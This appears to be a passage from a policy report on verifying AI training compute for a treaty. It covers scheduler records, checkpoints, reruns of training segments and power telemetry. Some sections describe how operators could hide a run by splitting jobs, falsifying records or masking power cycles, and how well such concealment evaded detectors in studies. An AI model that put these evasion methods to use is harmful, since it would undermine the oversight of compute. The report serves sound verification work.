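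The total also includes time that didn't advance the model. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a training campaign on a Korean cluster of 504 B200s, where restarts took an average of 33 minutes to load data and abnormal endings lost about an hour of training. At those rates, the example's total includes two half-hour false starts, half an hour of loading for each of the other seven starts, and an hour of lost work for each of the four longer attempts that ended in a server failure. Subtracting this time leaves about 305,000 chip-hours, or 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit. A treaty should therefore specify whether work that a job has to repeat counts toward the total.

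A careless search could cause a much larger error. By default, Slurm's listing command shows only the latest attempt under each job number, which would leave out five of the nine large records. An inspector who didn't ask for duplicates would calculate 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the real figure.

Counting only completed jobs would give an even worse estimate, 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5% of the chip-hours in the records that Konishi and colleagues studied. They explain that teams often set a generous maximum length for training and cancel the job once the model stops improving.

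### When one run is many jobs

Splitting a run into many jobs is normal. Meta's research clusters stop every job after seven days, so a longer run needs several. The Apertus team chained its jobs so that each started only after the previous one ended, and continued a run of about three months through successive allocations. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the team sometimes trained the next version only in night and weekend slots. Lablup counted 224 multi-server sessions in 73 days of its campaign. Some of the automatic retries shared a task name, which made them easy to group.

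An operator could hide a run by splitting it into jobs with different names, users and numbers of chips. Inspectors could still look for large jobs that start soon after another ends, or that read the same checkpoint files. If that fails, they can add up the computing used by every large job on the site. Like the limit calculated from an inventory, that total could clear a lightly used site but probably not a busy one.

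### When one job hides several

A single long job in Slurm's database may cover many programs, because a user can hold a large allocation for weeks and start one program after another inside it. Slurm records each program separately only if the user launches it as a step.

A user who holds 2,048 B200s for 30 days could perform 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization, enough for one run at nearly five times the limit or five runs just below it. The user could also leave the chips idle. On the Korean cluster, Lablup found that operators assigned single-server jobs to slow machines to keep those machines out of the main training job. An allocation can also include chips the user didn't request. On Perlmutter, an American supercomputer, Slurm allocates all four GPUs on a server even to users who request fewer, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*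 (2025).

Job names are even less reliable, because any user can choose a misleading one and Slurm doesn't check names against the work. A training run could be called "weather-forecast" or "chatbot-test". The server list, times and end state are better evidence because the scheduler fills them in itself, although an operator who controls the database could falsify them too. If "chatbot-test" held 2,048 chips for a week and restarted on all of them whenever one server failed, inspectors should ask for its script and output.

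### When a tenant runs the scheduler

In a cloud data center, the owner may have no job records, because some customers rent whole servers and install their own copy of Slurm or Kubernetes. The owner can see that a customer has rented 256 servers, but not which jobs ran on them.

Billing records partly fill this gap. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) points out that cloud providers already record which hardware each customer requests and how long they use it. It considers these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Customers can more easily falsify their names and other identifying details. Providers normally don't inspect their customers' code and data, so billing records can't show which model a customer trained.

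A bill is most useful for checking whether the tenant's own records are complete. Suppose the user in the twelve-record example was a tenant renting 2,048 B200s for 30 days. The bill would show about 1.47 million chip-hours, while the twelve records account for only about 322,000. The remaining chip-hours would be enough for another 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization. The tenant may have left the chips idle, since providers charge for reserved servers whether or not anyone uses them, but the tenant would need other records to show that.

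Tenants can also spread a run over several accounts or providers so that no single bill reaches the limit. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a bank transfer to avoid automatic reporting. They suggest that providers also estimate how fast each customer can compute, because a customer with enough chips to reach the limit quickly deserves attention even if its total at one provider is low.

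Bills are weaker evidence when the data center's owner is also the AI developer, because the customer is then another department of the same company, which could change both sets of records.

If an outside tenant rents the servers, a freeze that binds only the operator would leave the tenant free to delete its job records. The tenant could also return the servers, which cloud providers normally wipe before renting them out again. A freeze should therefore also bind the tenant and require the operator to set aside any returned servers without wiping their disks.

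## Checkpoints and other files a training run leaves behind

Scheduler records can show that one job held thousands of chips for weeks, but they rarely show whether the job was training. The files the job wrote to storage are better evidence of whether it was. The most useful is the checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training so that the run can resume after a failure. To make full use of a checkpoint, inspectors also need the code, settings, logs and lists of data that the training team leaves behind.

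### What a full checkpoint contains

A training program repeats the same step many thousands of times. It runs the model on a batch of data, measures the error, calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error (the gradient), and adjusts the parameters slightly. To resume after a crash as if nothing had happened, the program needs more than the parameters, which engineers also call weights. A full checkpoint also holds:

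- the optimizer state, which consists of running averages of past gradients and affects the size of the next adjustment
- the step counter and the position in the learning-rate schedule
- the state of the random number generators
- the position in the training data

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that leaving out any of these can change the rest of the run, even if the saved weights look plausible. A copy of the weights alone is enough to run the model but not to repeat its training.

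The optimizer state takes up most of the space in a checkpoint. In a common mixed-precision setup, the chips do most of their arithmetic with 16-bit weights, while the optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy and two running averages.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
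| Average of past gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of past squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Counters, random state, data position | Almost none | Very small |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |

Real checkpoints are close to this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501.3 billion parameters. Each full checkpoint from pretraining (the long first stage of training) took up 7.7 TB, or about 15 bytes per parameter. The 16-bit weights alone would take up about 1 TB, and a version compressed to 4 bits would take up about a quarter of that.

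A 14 TB checkpoint is much better evidence of training than 2 TB of weights, because the checkpoint includes optimizer state, which a server running a chatbot doesn't need. An operator who wanted to hide a training run could delete the optimizer state and keep the finished model.

### How often large runs save, and where the copies sit

Beam's pretraining run saved a full checkpoint every 250 steps. It produced roughly 1,900 checkpoints over about 22 days, or about one every quarter of an hour. Its main reinforcement-learning run saved a checkpoint every two steps, and each took up 14.5 TB. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model, with 1.6 billion parameters, whose training run saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 45 minutes. The team published all of these checkpoints, whereas most teams delete older ones to save space.

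Saving a checkpoint used to stop training while the program wrote to disk. Many programs now copy the checkpoint from the chips' memory to the server's main memory, let training continue, and write the copy to disk in the background. For a model with 3 billion parameters, *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) measured an interruption of 8.4 seconds with this staged saving, compared with 28.6 seconds without it. The next save still could not start until the background write finished.

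Some systems deliberately leave recent checkpoints in memory. In an example from *BitSnap* (2025), a run at step 100 still has its copies from steps 60 and 80 in server memory, in case the newest one is damaged. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small copies, containing only what has changed, in the memory of the same server and its neighbors, and sends complete copies to remote storage.

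A freeze that covered only files on disk would miss the copies in memory. The freeze would also have to protect the complete copy that each partial copy builds on, because a partial copy records only changes and is useless without the original. The simplest rule would require the operator to save one full copy to disk as soon as the request arrives. For a run like Beam's, the operator would only have to keep the next scheduled checkpoint.

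Stopping a training job doesn't necessarily destroy a checkpoint that has already been copied to server memory. Reflection AI runs the program that saves checkpoints separately from the training program, so the saving program can finish writing a checkpoint even if the training job crashes. An order to halt training should therefore require the servers to stay powered on until the write is complete.

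### The companion files

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists records that a developer could attach to a model to document how it was made. They include the dataset versions and sampling rules, training scripts, software environment, main settings, random seeds, chip type, and start and end times. A data manifest lists the files in a dataset, often with a fingerprint of each. Most of these records are tiny compared with a checkpoint, so preserving them in a freeze would take little storage.

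Large teams already keep much of this for their own use. Reflection AI locked the code before each major run and built a software image that every restart used. During the run, the engineer on duty recorded each failure and restart in a shared log. The training program recorded measurements of the model's health every ten steps, including the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Teams also test checkpoints on standard benchmarks during training, and the dated results can show when a model reached a given level of ability.

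Inspectors could check the logbook against the scheduler's restart records. For Beam's pretraining run, the two would have to agree on 103 recoveries.

Outside companies may hold some of these files. Reflection AI sent basic measurements such as the loss to an external experiment tracker, which stores results so researchers can compare runs. It sent detailed timing records to Datadog, a monitoring company. These copies are harder to falsify secretly than a file on the operator's own disk, but the operator can often delete them from its account. A freeze should therefore cover the operator's accounts with such services as well as the data center.

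A loss curve alone is weak evidence. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) fabricated parts of training runs by repeating genuine measurements with added noise. The best statistical detector they tested rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Catching the fabrications required repeating some of the training.

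### What inspectors can learn without repeating the training

A checkpoint is direct evidence that a model exists, and inspectors can load it and test its abilities. The saved configuration gives the number of parameters. If the position in the data has survived too, inspectors can estimate the size of the run with a standard approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens processed

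Beam's pretraining comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens), more than three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The calculation uses 23.4 billion parameters because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only that many of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token. An inspector who used the full count would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of 21.

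The scheduler's records provide a check on this figure, because the number of chip-hours should be consistent with the number of tokens. Beam's 6,144 chips ran for 21.9 days, so 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP implies that they averaged about 13% of their peak rate. Reflection AI reports that the chips ran at 18% of peak while the program was executing steps, and that productive training took up 77% of the total time. Multiplying the two gives about 14%, close to the first estimate.

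The same comparison shows that chip-hours alone can be misleading. At the 40% utilization assumed in earlier examples, Beam's chip-hours would have implied a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the real size. An operator whose run was inefficient but lawful would therefore have good reason to preserve its checkpoints.

### How inspectors would rerun a segment

The operator's software writes the counters in a checkpoint, so inspectors need to test them, which they can do by repeating part of the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces the method to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. A developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used, and a checker repeats the training for some of the intervals to see whether the results match the saved weights.

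In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to arms control. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would collect the logs from a sample of chips. The developer would then have to hand over a training transcript (the checkpoints, data and settings of a run) that explained the logged fingerprints.

Without special logging on the chips, a rerun after a challenge inspection would go roughly as follows:

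1. The operator gives the inspectors a list of the surviving checkpoints, with a fingerprint of each, before learning which ones they will test.
2. The inspectors randomly choose pairs of neighboring checkpoints.
3. They load the earlier checkpoint of a pair, including its optimizer state, along with the code, settings and data for that part of the run.
4. They run the recorded number of steps.
5. They compare the resulting weights with the later checkpoint.
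6. They check that each segment starts with the weights that the previous one ended with, and that the last segment ends with the finished model.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that without the last step, an operator could present genuine segments from one run alongside the finished model from another.

As with a random sample of chips, the number of segments to test depends on how much fabrication the inspectors want to detect. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated, and rerunning a fabricated segment always exposes it, the probability of catching at least one by testing *k* random segments is about 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With 10% of the segments fabricated, ten tests have a 65% chance of finding one, and 29 tests have a 95% chance. Random testing would probably miss a single altered segment.

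This calculation assumes that checkpoints from the whole run survive. If only the last two remain, the inspectors can rerun only the segment between them, which for Beam would cover about 15 minutes of a three-week run. A freeze helps most when the run is still in progress, because the operator has to keep each new checkpoint. A run that saved as often as Beam's would add 80 or 90 checkpoints in a one-day access window.

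Baker and colleagues write that inspectors need to establish both that the declared training produces the claimed results and that there is no practical way to create the same records without doing the training. Rerunning segments tests only the first. For example, a developer could write "training" code that copies prepared weights out of the data files, and a rerun would reproduce the result perfectly.

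They propose extra checks to rule out such tricks. Inspectors could confirm that the code has the normal structure of a training program, or that each checkpoint has partly memorized the data it saw most recently. They could also require random starting weights and a random order of data, but developers would have to agree to that before the run. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers have done only limited tests of these methods and that someone may find a new way around them.

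In a challenge inspection, reruns may be most useful to an innocent operator, who could use them to support its compute accounting by confirming that a permitted run used the chip-hours in question. Inspectors would need to watch for exaggerated compute use. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater could hide other uses of its chips by claiming to have run the same work several times, or by adding useless calculations to the code without having run them.

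### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums into thousands of parts, and the order can vary with the type of chip, the number of chips and the software version. The small differences can build up over many steps.

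Developers can force calculations to run in a fixed order. *DASH* (2026) reports that companies increasingly train this way, although it can reduce training speed by up to 37.9%. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps exactly on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but they trained only small add-on sets of weights. With a fixed order, inspectors who rerun training steps on the same kind of chip with the same software might get an exact match, so a freeze should stop the operator from deleting the software image or the record of driver versions.

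Getting identical results on different kinds of chip is harder. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B so that anyone can repeat any step on a single machine, even one with a different brand of chip, and get exactly the same numbers. Training this way was about five times slower than with optimized standard software. Few operators would accept that slowdown on large runs just to make a possible inspection easier.

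Inspectors could instead allow for small differences. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much gradients differ when honest parties repeat the same training on different chips, and rejected only reruns that differed by more. Their method caught every shortcut they tested, including skipped data and lower-precision arithmetic. It wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments when they varied settings such as the data or the checker's chips.

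The allowance can also be too loose. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' image models, honest reruns differed so much that a segment passed even though the forger had computed only 35 of its 50 steps. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters, about a millionth of Beam's.

A mismatch in a rerun doesn't prove cheating. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya notes that a hardware fault or an error in the inspectors' software could also cause one. He wants the parties to agree in advance on further steps to identify the cause. A freeze should therefore require the operator to keep the original files until any dispute over a rerun is resolved, which may be long after the inspectors have left.

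### What a rerun would cost

Rerunning 29 of Beam's 1,900 segments would take about 1.5% of the original computation, or 5 × 10²² FLOP. The inspectors would also need enough chips to hold the model, and a 7.7 TB checkpoint alone fills the memory of 96 H100s. With 128 H100s, the rerun would take about 12 days at 40% utilization, or 22 days at the 21% that Reflection AI achieved in steady training.

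A shorter test would rerun only the first ten steps of each chosen segment and compare the loss with the logged value. That would take less than a day on the same cluster. It would show that the checkpoint, data and log belong together, but not that the rest of the segment led to the next checkpoint.

The inspectors' cluster would itself be large enough to fall under MIRI's draft, and it would hold another country's most valuable software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes doing the reruns in a data center that both sides trust, and estimates that the method could be ready in one to five years. Until such a data center exists, a freeze could preserve the material needed for a rerun, but nobody could carry out the rerun.

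### If only the final weights survive

Inspectors can still use the final weights to confirm that the model exists, count its parameters and test it. But the weights don't record how many tokens it was trained on. A model built like Beam would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after about 7 trillion tokens, and the file would be the same size after 5 trillion as after 20 trillion. Comparing its test scores with those of known models would give only a rough estimate of the computing used, since better data or methods can produce the same ability with less.

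Inspectors should also compare the weights with those of published models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a close resemblance would suggest that the operator started from an open model. The draft's lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training would then apply.

The companion files matter most in this case because a configuration file and a log of tokens processed would together supply the missing numbers for the estimate. However, inspectors couldn't check those numbers by rerunning any computation.

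### If the checkpoints exist but the data is gone

Without the data, inspectors can't repeat even one training step, but they can still check whether a series of checkpoints looks like a real run. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the weights change without abrupt jumps and that performance improves at the rate normally seen as models train on more data. These checks are less reliable than a rerun because normal training varies a lot.

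The training data may take up more space than the checkpoints. Beam trained on 13.7 trillion different tokens, some of them several times. At four bytes per token, the data takes up about 55 TB, about as much as seven full checkpoints. An operator could delete it after the run for an ordinary reason, such as an expired license.

A good manifest can make some of the loss recoverable. For OPEN-1B, the random seed and the list of files determine the exact order of the data, so anyone with the same files can rebuild every batch. But the files must contain the processed text. Reflection AI extracted its web text with its own software and filtered it heavily, so the public web pages alone wouldn't be enough. If an operator can't keep everything, a freeze should at least protect the data for the segments between surviving checkpoints.

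### When the run was reinforcement learning

Reflection AI's reinforcement-learning system used up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for inference. The inference chips ran the model as it attempted tasks such as fixing software. The training chips updated the model's weights according to how well these attempts, called rollouts, scored.

Rollouts are easy to lose because a finished rollout stays on the inference servers until the training chips fetch it, and it can disappear if the inference program shuts down first. When the training program crashes, Reflection AI's system returns to the last checkpoint and generates new rollouts instead of recreating the old ones. A freeze that kept the checkpoints but not the rollouts would leave inspectors with the same problem as missing data.

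Inspectors can repeat the update to the weights if the rollouts and their scores survive, but regenerating the rollouts is much harder. The system sends new weights directly from the training chips to the inference chips, so some versions never reach disk, and a long rollout may begin under one version and end under another. Even with the right weights, a model can give different answers to the same prompt depending on how many other requests the server is handling. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a fix for this initially added about 61.5% overhead, which later work reduced to about 34%.

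Inspectors could instead calculate how likely the saved weights were to produce the recorded rollouts. But inference software and training software give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, found that the typical difference was 65% to 96% as large as the change from one training step. The check could therefore expose rollouts from an unrelated model, but it would not reliably distinguish neighboring versions of the same model. Their system removes the difference with almost no loss of speed, whereas earlier methods could reduce training throughput by up to 91%.

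The size of the run is also harder to establish. The six-operation formula counts only the tokens the model trained on. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter used, and the checkpoint's counters leave out rollouts that the developer discards. Inspectors would need the inference servers' counts of generated tokens, so a freeze should list those too.

The finished model's checkpoints may not include the reinforcement-learning run. To make the final version of Beam, Reflection AI went back to a checkpoint from before that run and trained it to imitate two "teacher" models, one of which the run had produced. An inspector who followed only the finished model's checkpoints would miss that run, which used over 10,000 chips. A freeze should therefore cover the checkpoints of every model on the site.

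### If someone trained the weights elsewhere and copied them in

A successful rerun shows that the checkpoints, code and data belong together, but it doesn't show where the training took place. Anyone can download OPEN-1B's published checkpoints and data and repeat its training steps without having trained the model. A secret model can also be copied quickly, since a full checkpoint for a trillion parameters could cross a 100-gigabit network link in about 19 minutes.

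An operator could therefore claim that a model it trained came from somewhere else. If it names a public model, inspectors can compare the files, and an exact match would confirm the claim. For other models, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to declare the training history of any model used for large-scale inference. The operator would then have to say who trained the model, and inspectors could ask that developer for the earlier checkpoints.

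To link a model to the building, inspectors would need records that wouldn't be copied along with a checkpoint. Scheduler records could show whether a large enough job was running when the files appeared. Training programs often write a separate file for each chip or group of chips, so the number of files may match the number of chips in the job. The servers' own disks may also hold traces, such as the compiled chip code that Reflection AI's system stores there to speed up restarts. Finding these files across hundreds of servers would be good evidence that the training program had run on them. A freeze that covered only the shared storage system would let the operator wipe those disks.

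## What power and cooling records show

An operator can copy a checkpoint into a building from anywhere, but the electricity for a training run has to reach the chips running it. Power records therefore tie computing to a place and a time. They usually show when a site was busy and how heavily its chips were used, which an inventory can't show. They may also show that the work was training, depending mostly on how often the meter took a reading. The clearest sign of training is a rise and fall in power that repeats every second or so, but most building meters average over much longer periods.

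### From the chip to the utility meter

Power enters a data center from the grid, passes through transformers and a main switchboard, and usually goes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries cover short interruptions. It then runs to the racks, where smaller power supplies convert it for the servers. Any of these points may have a meter. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, warn that a measurement at one point does not by itself establish what happened at another.

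| Where | Typical interval between readings | What the reading covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | About a second, if software saves the readings | One chip's power, temperature and activity |
| Rack | 20 seconds to a minute | Chips, other processors and network equipment |
| Switchboard or building | Often a minute or more | Whole halls, sometimes including cooling |
| Utility billing meter | Often 15 minutes to an hour | All the energy the site buys |
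| Grid recorder | 1/30 or 1/60 of a second | Voltage and current at the grid connection |

The chip and rack intervals come from tests at Nebius, an AI cloud company. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that researchers read each GPU's power roughly every second, and Nebius supplied rack-meter readings at 20-second and one-minute intervals. Other operators may save readings more or less often.

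Rack readings can also be wrong. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) compared readings from the racks' own power supplies, at a cluster of about 100 megawatts, with those from an oscilloscope and from sensors on the electrical panels. The power-supply readings were consistently too high. The team reduced the error by using the 70th percentile of the readings instead of the maximum. A freeze should preserve the rules for such corrections along with the readings, since inspectors could otherwise overestimate how much energy a job used.

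Readings get slower farther from the chip, except for those from grid recorders. These are usually phasor measurement units (PMUs), which utilities install to study disturbances on the grid. Many data centers have none nearby, but that is changing in North America. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has recommended that transmission owners require high-speed recorders at large loads. In May 2026, NERC (2026) issued its most serious level of alert about computational loads, including AI training, and listed recording equipment among the subjects needing immediate action. Latitude Media's *NERC sounds the alarm that data centers risk overtaxing the grid* reported that grid planners had until August 3 to respond.

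NERC's board adopted its first reliability standards for computational loads in October, though Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that they are not yet enforceable. In November, NERC and the grid operator PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These standards and proposals may give inspectors high-speed power records that the data center operator doesn't hold, although they are unrelated to AI treaties.

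### When a site was working, and how hard

Ordinary building power readings are good enough to check the scheduler's records. In the twelve-record example, job 7205 stopped at 08:00 on day 2 and restarted at 08:30. The job's 2,048 B200 chips would have drawn roughly 3.7 megawatts, at about 1.8 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server. A one-minute log should show the building's power dropping by most of that amount for half an hour. If the power stayed level, either the scheduler's record is false or another job used the chips.

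Energy totals can also put an upper limit on how large a run could have been. An H100-class site draws about one kilowatt per chip, so 700,000 chip-hours, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization, would take about 700 megawatt-hours. A 10-megawatt site at full power uses that much in about three days. Clearing a site of such a run requires stricter assumptions, full utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which reduce the figure to 140 megawatt-hours.

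Idle servers complicate this because they draw power without training anything. If 10,000 idle chips and their servers drew two megawatts, they would use 1,440 megawatt-hours in a month, ten times the strict limit. A month of flat readings at the idle level would be much better evidence that no training took place than the monthly total on a bill.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a more careful upper limit on how much hidden computing is consistent with a power record. The same researchers concede in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that energy is only a weak limit if the operator is trying to deceive the inspectors. Power records are therefore a poor substitute for the token counts and checkpoints that could establish a run's size.

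A utility's records can also make it look as if work has stopped when it hasn't. On July 22, 2026, a single transmission line fault in the service area of Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, caused data centers to switch about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup power. The utility's meters would have recorded a sudden drop in demand, though many of the chips probably kept working. Cheerla and Yogarathnam point out that a drop in workload and a switch to backup power can look identical at the grid connection. Inspectors need the UPS and generator logs to tell them apart. A site that generates all its own electricity may have no utility record.

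### Why cooling data follows the load slowly

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant carries the heat away from the chips, passes it to a second water loop, and that loop releases it outside through chillers or cooling towers. Operators usually record the water's temperature and flow, from which inspectors can calculate the heat:

heat removed = water flow × specific heat of water × temperature rise

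Cooling water that flows at 239 kilograms per second and warms by 10°C carries away 10 megawatts of heat. The sensors that measure the water's flow and temperature are separate from the power meters, so an operator who falsified one set of records would have to falsify the other to match.

Cooling water takes time to warm up. If the loop holds 50 tonnes, warming it by one degree Celsius takes about 209 megajoules, which an extra five megawatts of computing would supply in about 42 seconds. The pipes and other metal also absorb some of the heat, the warm water has to travel to the sensor, and pumps and fans adjust gradually, so the full change may take many minutes to appear.

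Brief changes in power hardly show up in cooling data. If training power fell by three megawatts for a third of a second, 50 tonnes of cooling water would end up about 0.005°C cooler. Cooling data could help date the start and end of a job that ran for days, but it could not reveal a one-second cycle. The electricity used for cooling is even harder to interpret, because chillers use more of it on hot days regardless of the chips' workload.

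### Why training draws power in a cycle

In each training step, the chips draw a lot of power while calculating their updates and less while combining them. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so thousands of chips draw less power at the same time, and the dips add up.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a widely used model of this pattern from published measurements. The modeled cycle repeats about once a second, with power high for 55% to 80% of each cycle and about 30% lower for the rest. Chips may also pause together while they save a checkpoint, as *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes.

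Inference has no such common rhythm, because users' requests arrive at different times and the servers add new requests to a batch as others finish. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes the resulting variation as random, whereas the software sets the timing of training. The combined fluctuation of 100 servers is 100 times that of one server if they fluctuate together, but only about ten times if they fluctuate independently. This is because independent fluctuations add up in proportion to the square root of the number of servers.

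The average power level is a weaker clue. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite an earlier cloud study in which training peaks came within about 3% of the rated maximum, while inference stayed about 21% below it. But a busy inference service could still draw more power than an inefficient training run.

Real cycles vary in length. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose power swings repeated at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. Beam, the model whose checkpoints Reflection AI described, took about 475,000 pretraining steps in 21.9 days. Excluding the 23% of that time that wasn't productive, steps averaged about three seconds each.

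The best public evidence from a real site comes from Dominion Energy, whose grid recorders monitored an AI training load for more than a year. They picked up a cycle of about 0.4 hertz, or one every 2.5 seconds, which engineers at first mistook for a grid stability problem. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) examines part of this record, taken at 30 readings a second from a 100-megawatt load. The pattern changed every few days or weeks as the site changed its work. On July 22, for example, the components at 0.4 and 0.8 hertz disappeared.

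If a scheduler record showed a large job ending that day, a utility's recording could confirm it and also show that the job's power had risen and fallen in a steady cycle. The match would be unusually strong because the two records come from different organizations. However, a utility may belong to the same government as the data center, so inspectors can't always treat its recording as independent.

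### What averaging leaves of the cycle

Many meters report the average power since the last reading. Averaging over a complete cycle cancels the highs against the lows. For a smooth cycle that repeats *f* times a second and a meter that averages over *T* seconds, the share of the swing that remains is:

share left = |sin(π*fT*) / (π*fT*)|

With a one-second cycle and half-second averages, the fraction of the swing that remains is sin(π/2) / (π/2), or 64%. With one-minute averages, the denominator is 60π. A sine is never larger than 1, so at most 1/(60π) of the swing remains, or about 0.5%. If the averaging period contains a whole number of cycles, none of the swing remains.

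| Averaging period | One-second cycle | 2.5-second cycle | 30-second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 second | 0% | 76% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 seconds | At most 1.6% | At most 4% | 41% |
| 60 seconds | At most 0.5% | At most 1.3% | At most 16% |
| 15 minutes | At most 0.04% | At most 0.09% | At most 1.1% |

Suppose a site's power falls by three megawatts and recovers once every second. Half-second averages would still show a swing of 1.9 megawatts. One-minute averages would show a swing of at most 16 kilowatts, which fans and ordinary changes in the workload would easily hide.

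A meter must also take at least two readings per cycle to show how fast the cycle repeats. With fewer, a fast cycle can look like a slow one. For example, a rack meter that reads every 20 seconds would make a 30-second cycle look like a 60-second one. The log would reflect a real change in power but give the wrong timing.

Most ordinary building records therefore can't show that a site was training a model. They could contain traces of an unusually slow cycle, but inspectors can't count on a suspected run having one.

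### Detecting training from a building's power

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether they could recognize training using a faster meter at the building. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated a data center's power using Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of inference. One main job accounted for 90% of the peak computing power, and eight smaller training jobs ran alongside it. The main job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the rest.

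The method divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for one strong frequency that persists from piece to piece, even if it drifts. Drift is common in real runs because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every step. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

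The tracking method caught at least 96% of unconcealed runs at every level of drift, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% when readings were averaged over a full second. A meter that filters out fast variations before taking each reading would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of cycles.

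These figures apply mainly to cycles lasting between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. The search covered frequencies down to 0.3 hertz, which would include Dominion's 0.4 hertz and, barely, Beam's three-second steps. Treaty inspectors would probably also want to search for slower cycles, which are easier to measure but take longer to establish.

A 1% false-alarm rate may also be too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would trigger about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over time, which reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day of monitoring.

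The researchers tested eight ways of concealing a run, at 46 settings. At 43 of the settings, the method still detected at least 95% of five-minute periods. The strongest concealment they found hid 73% of the periods, but the combined test caught 44% of those runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. This concealment didn't slow the computation down, but the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. Another setting required 267% more computing, and the test caught all of those runs within six hours.

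If those results held at a real site, a meter that began recording when the request was made would catch most concealed runs before a 24-hour access window ended. But Kimpson and colleagues measured the extra computing on a model with only 30 million parameters, and nobody has tested the detection method on a full data center. The simulation also left out reinforcement learning. Most of the chips in Beam's reinforcement-learning run were doing inference, so most of the power use would have followed inference's less regular pattern.

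### Detecting training from the chips themselves

Chip readings can reveal training even when they are taken too infrequently to show its cycle. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine counters already available on NVIDIA chips: power, temperature, memory use, two clock speeds, how busy the chip and its memory are, and the rates at which data moves in and out. Software read the counters once a second without slowing the work.

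Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to servers with eight B200s. The runs covered training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and physics simulations. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify the runs. It was 98.2% accurate and mislabeled 3.06% of the non-training runs as training. Five seconds of readings gave nearly the same accuracy as 30.

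The method works at one reading a second because it uses more than the rhythm of the training steps. Training also affects how much memory a chip uses, how much energy it consumes, and how its power changes with its memory activity. Inspectors could apply a similar test to saved readings from a run that ended before the request, if the operator saved enough of the counters. They could not assume the same accuracy if the operator saved only power readings.

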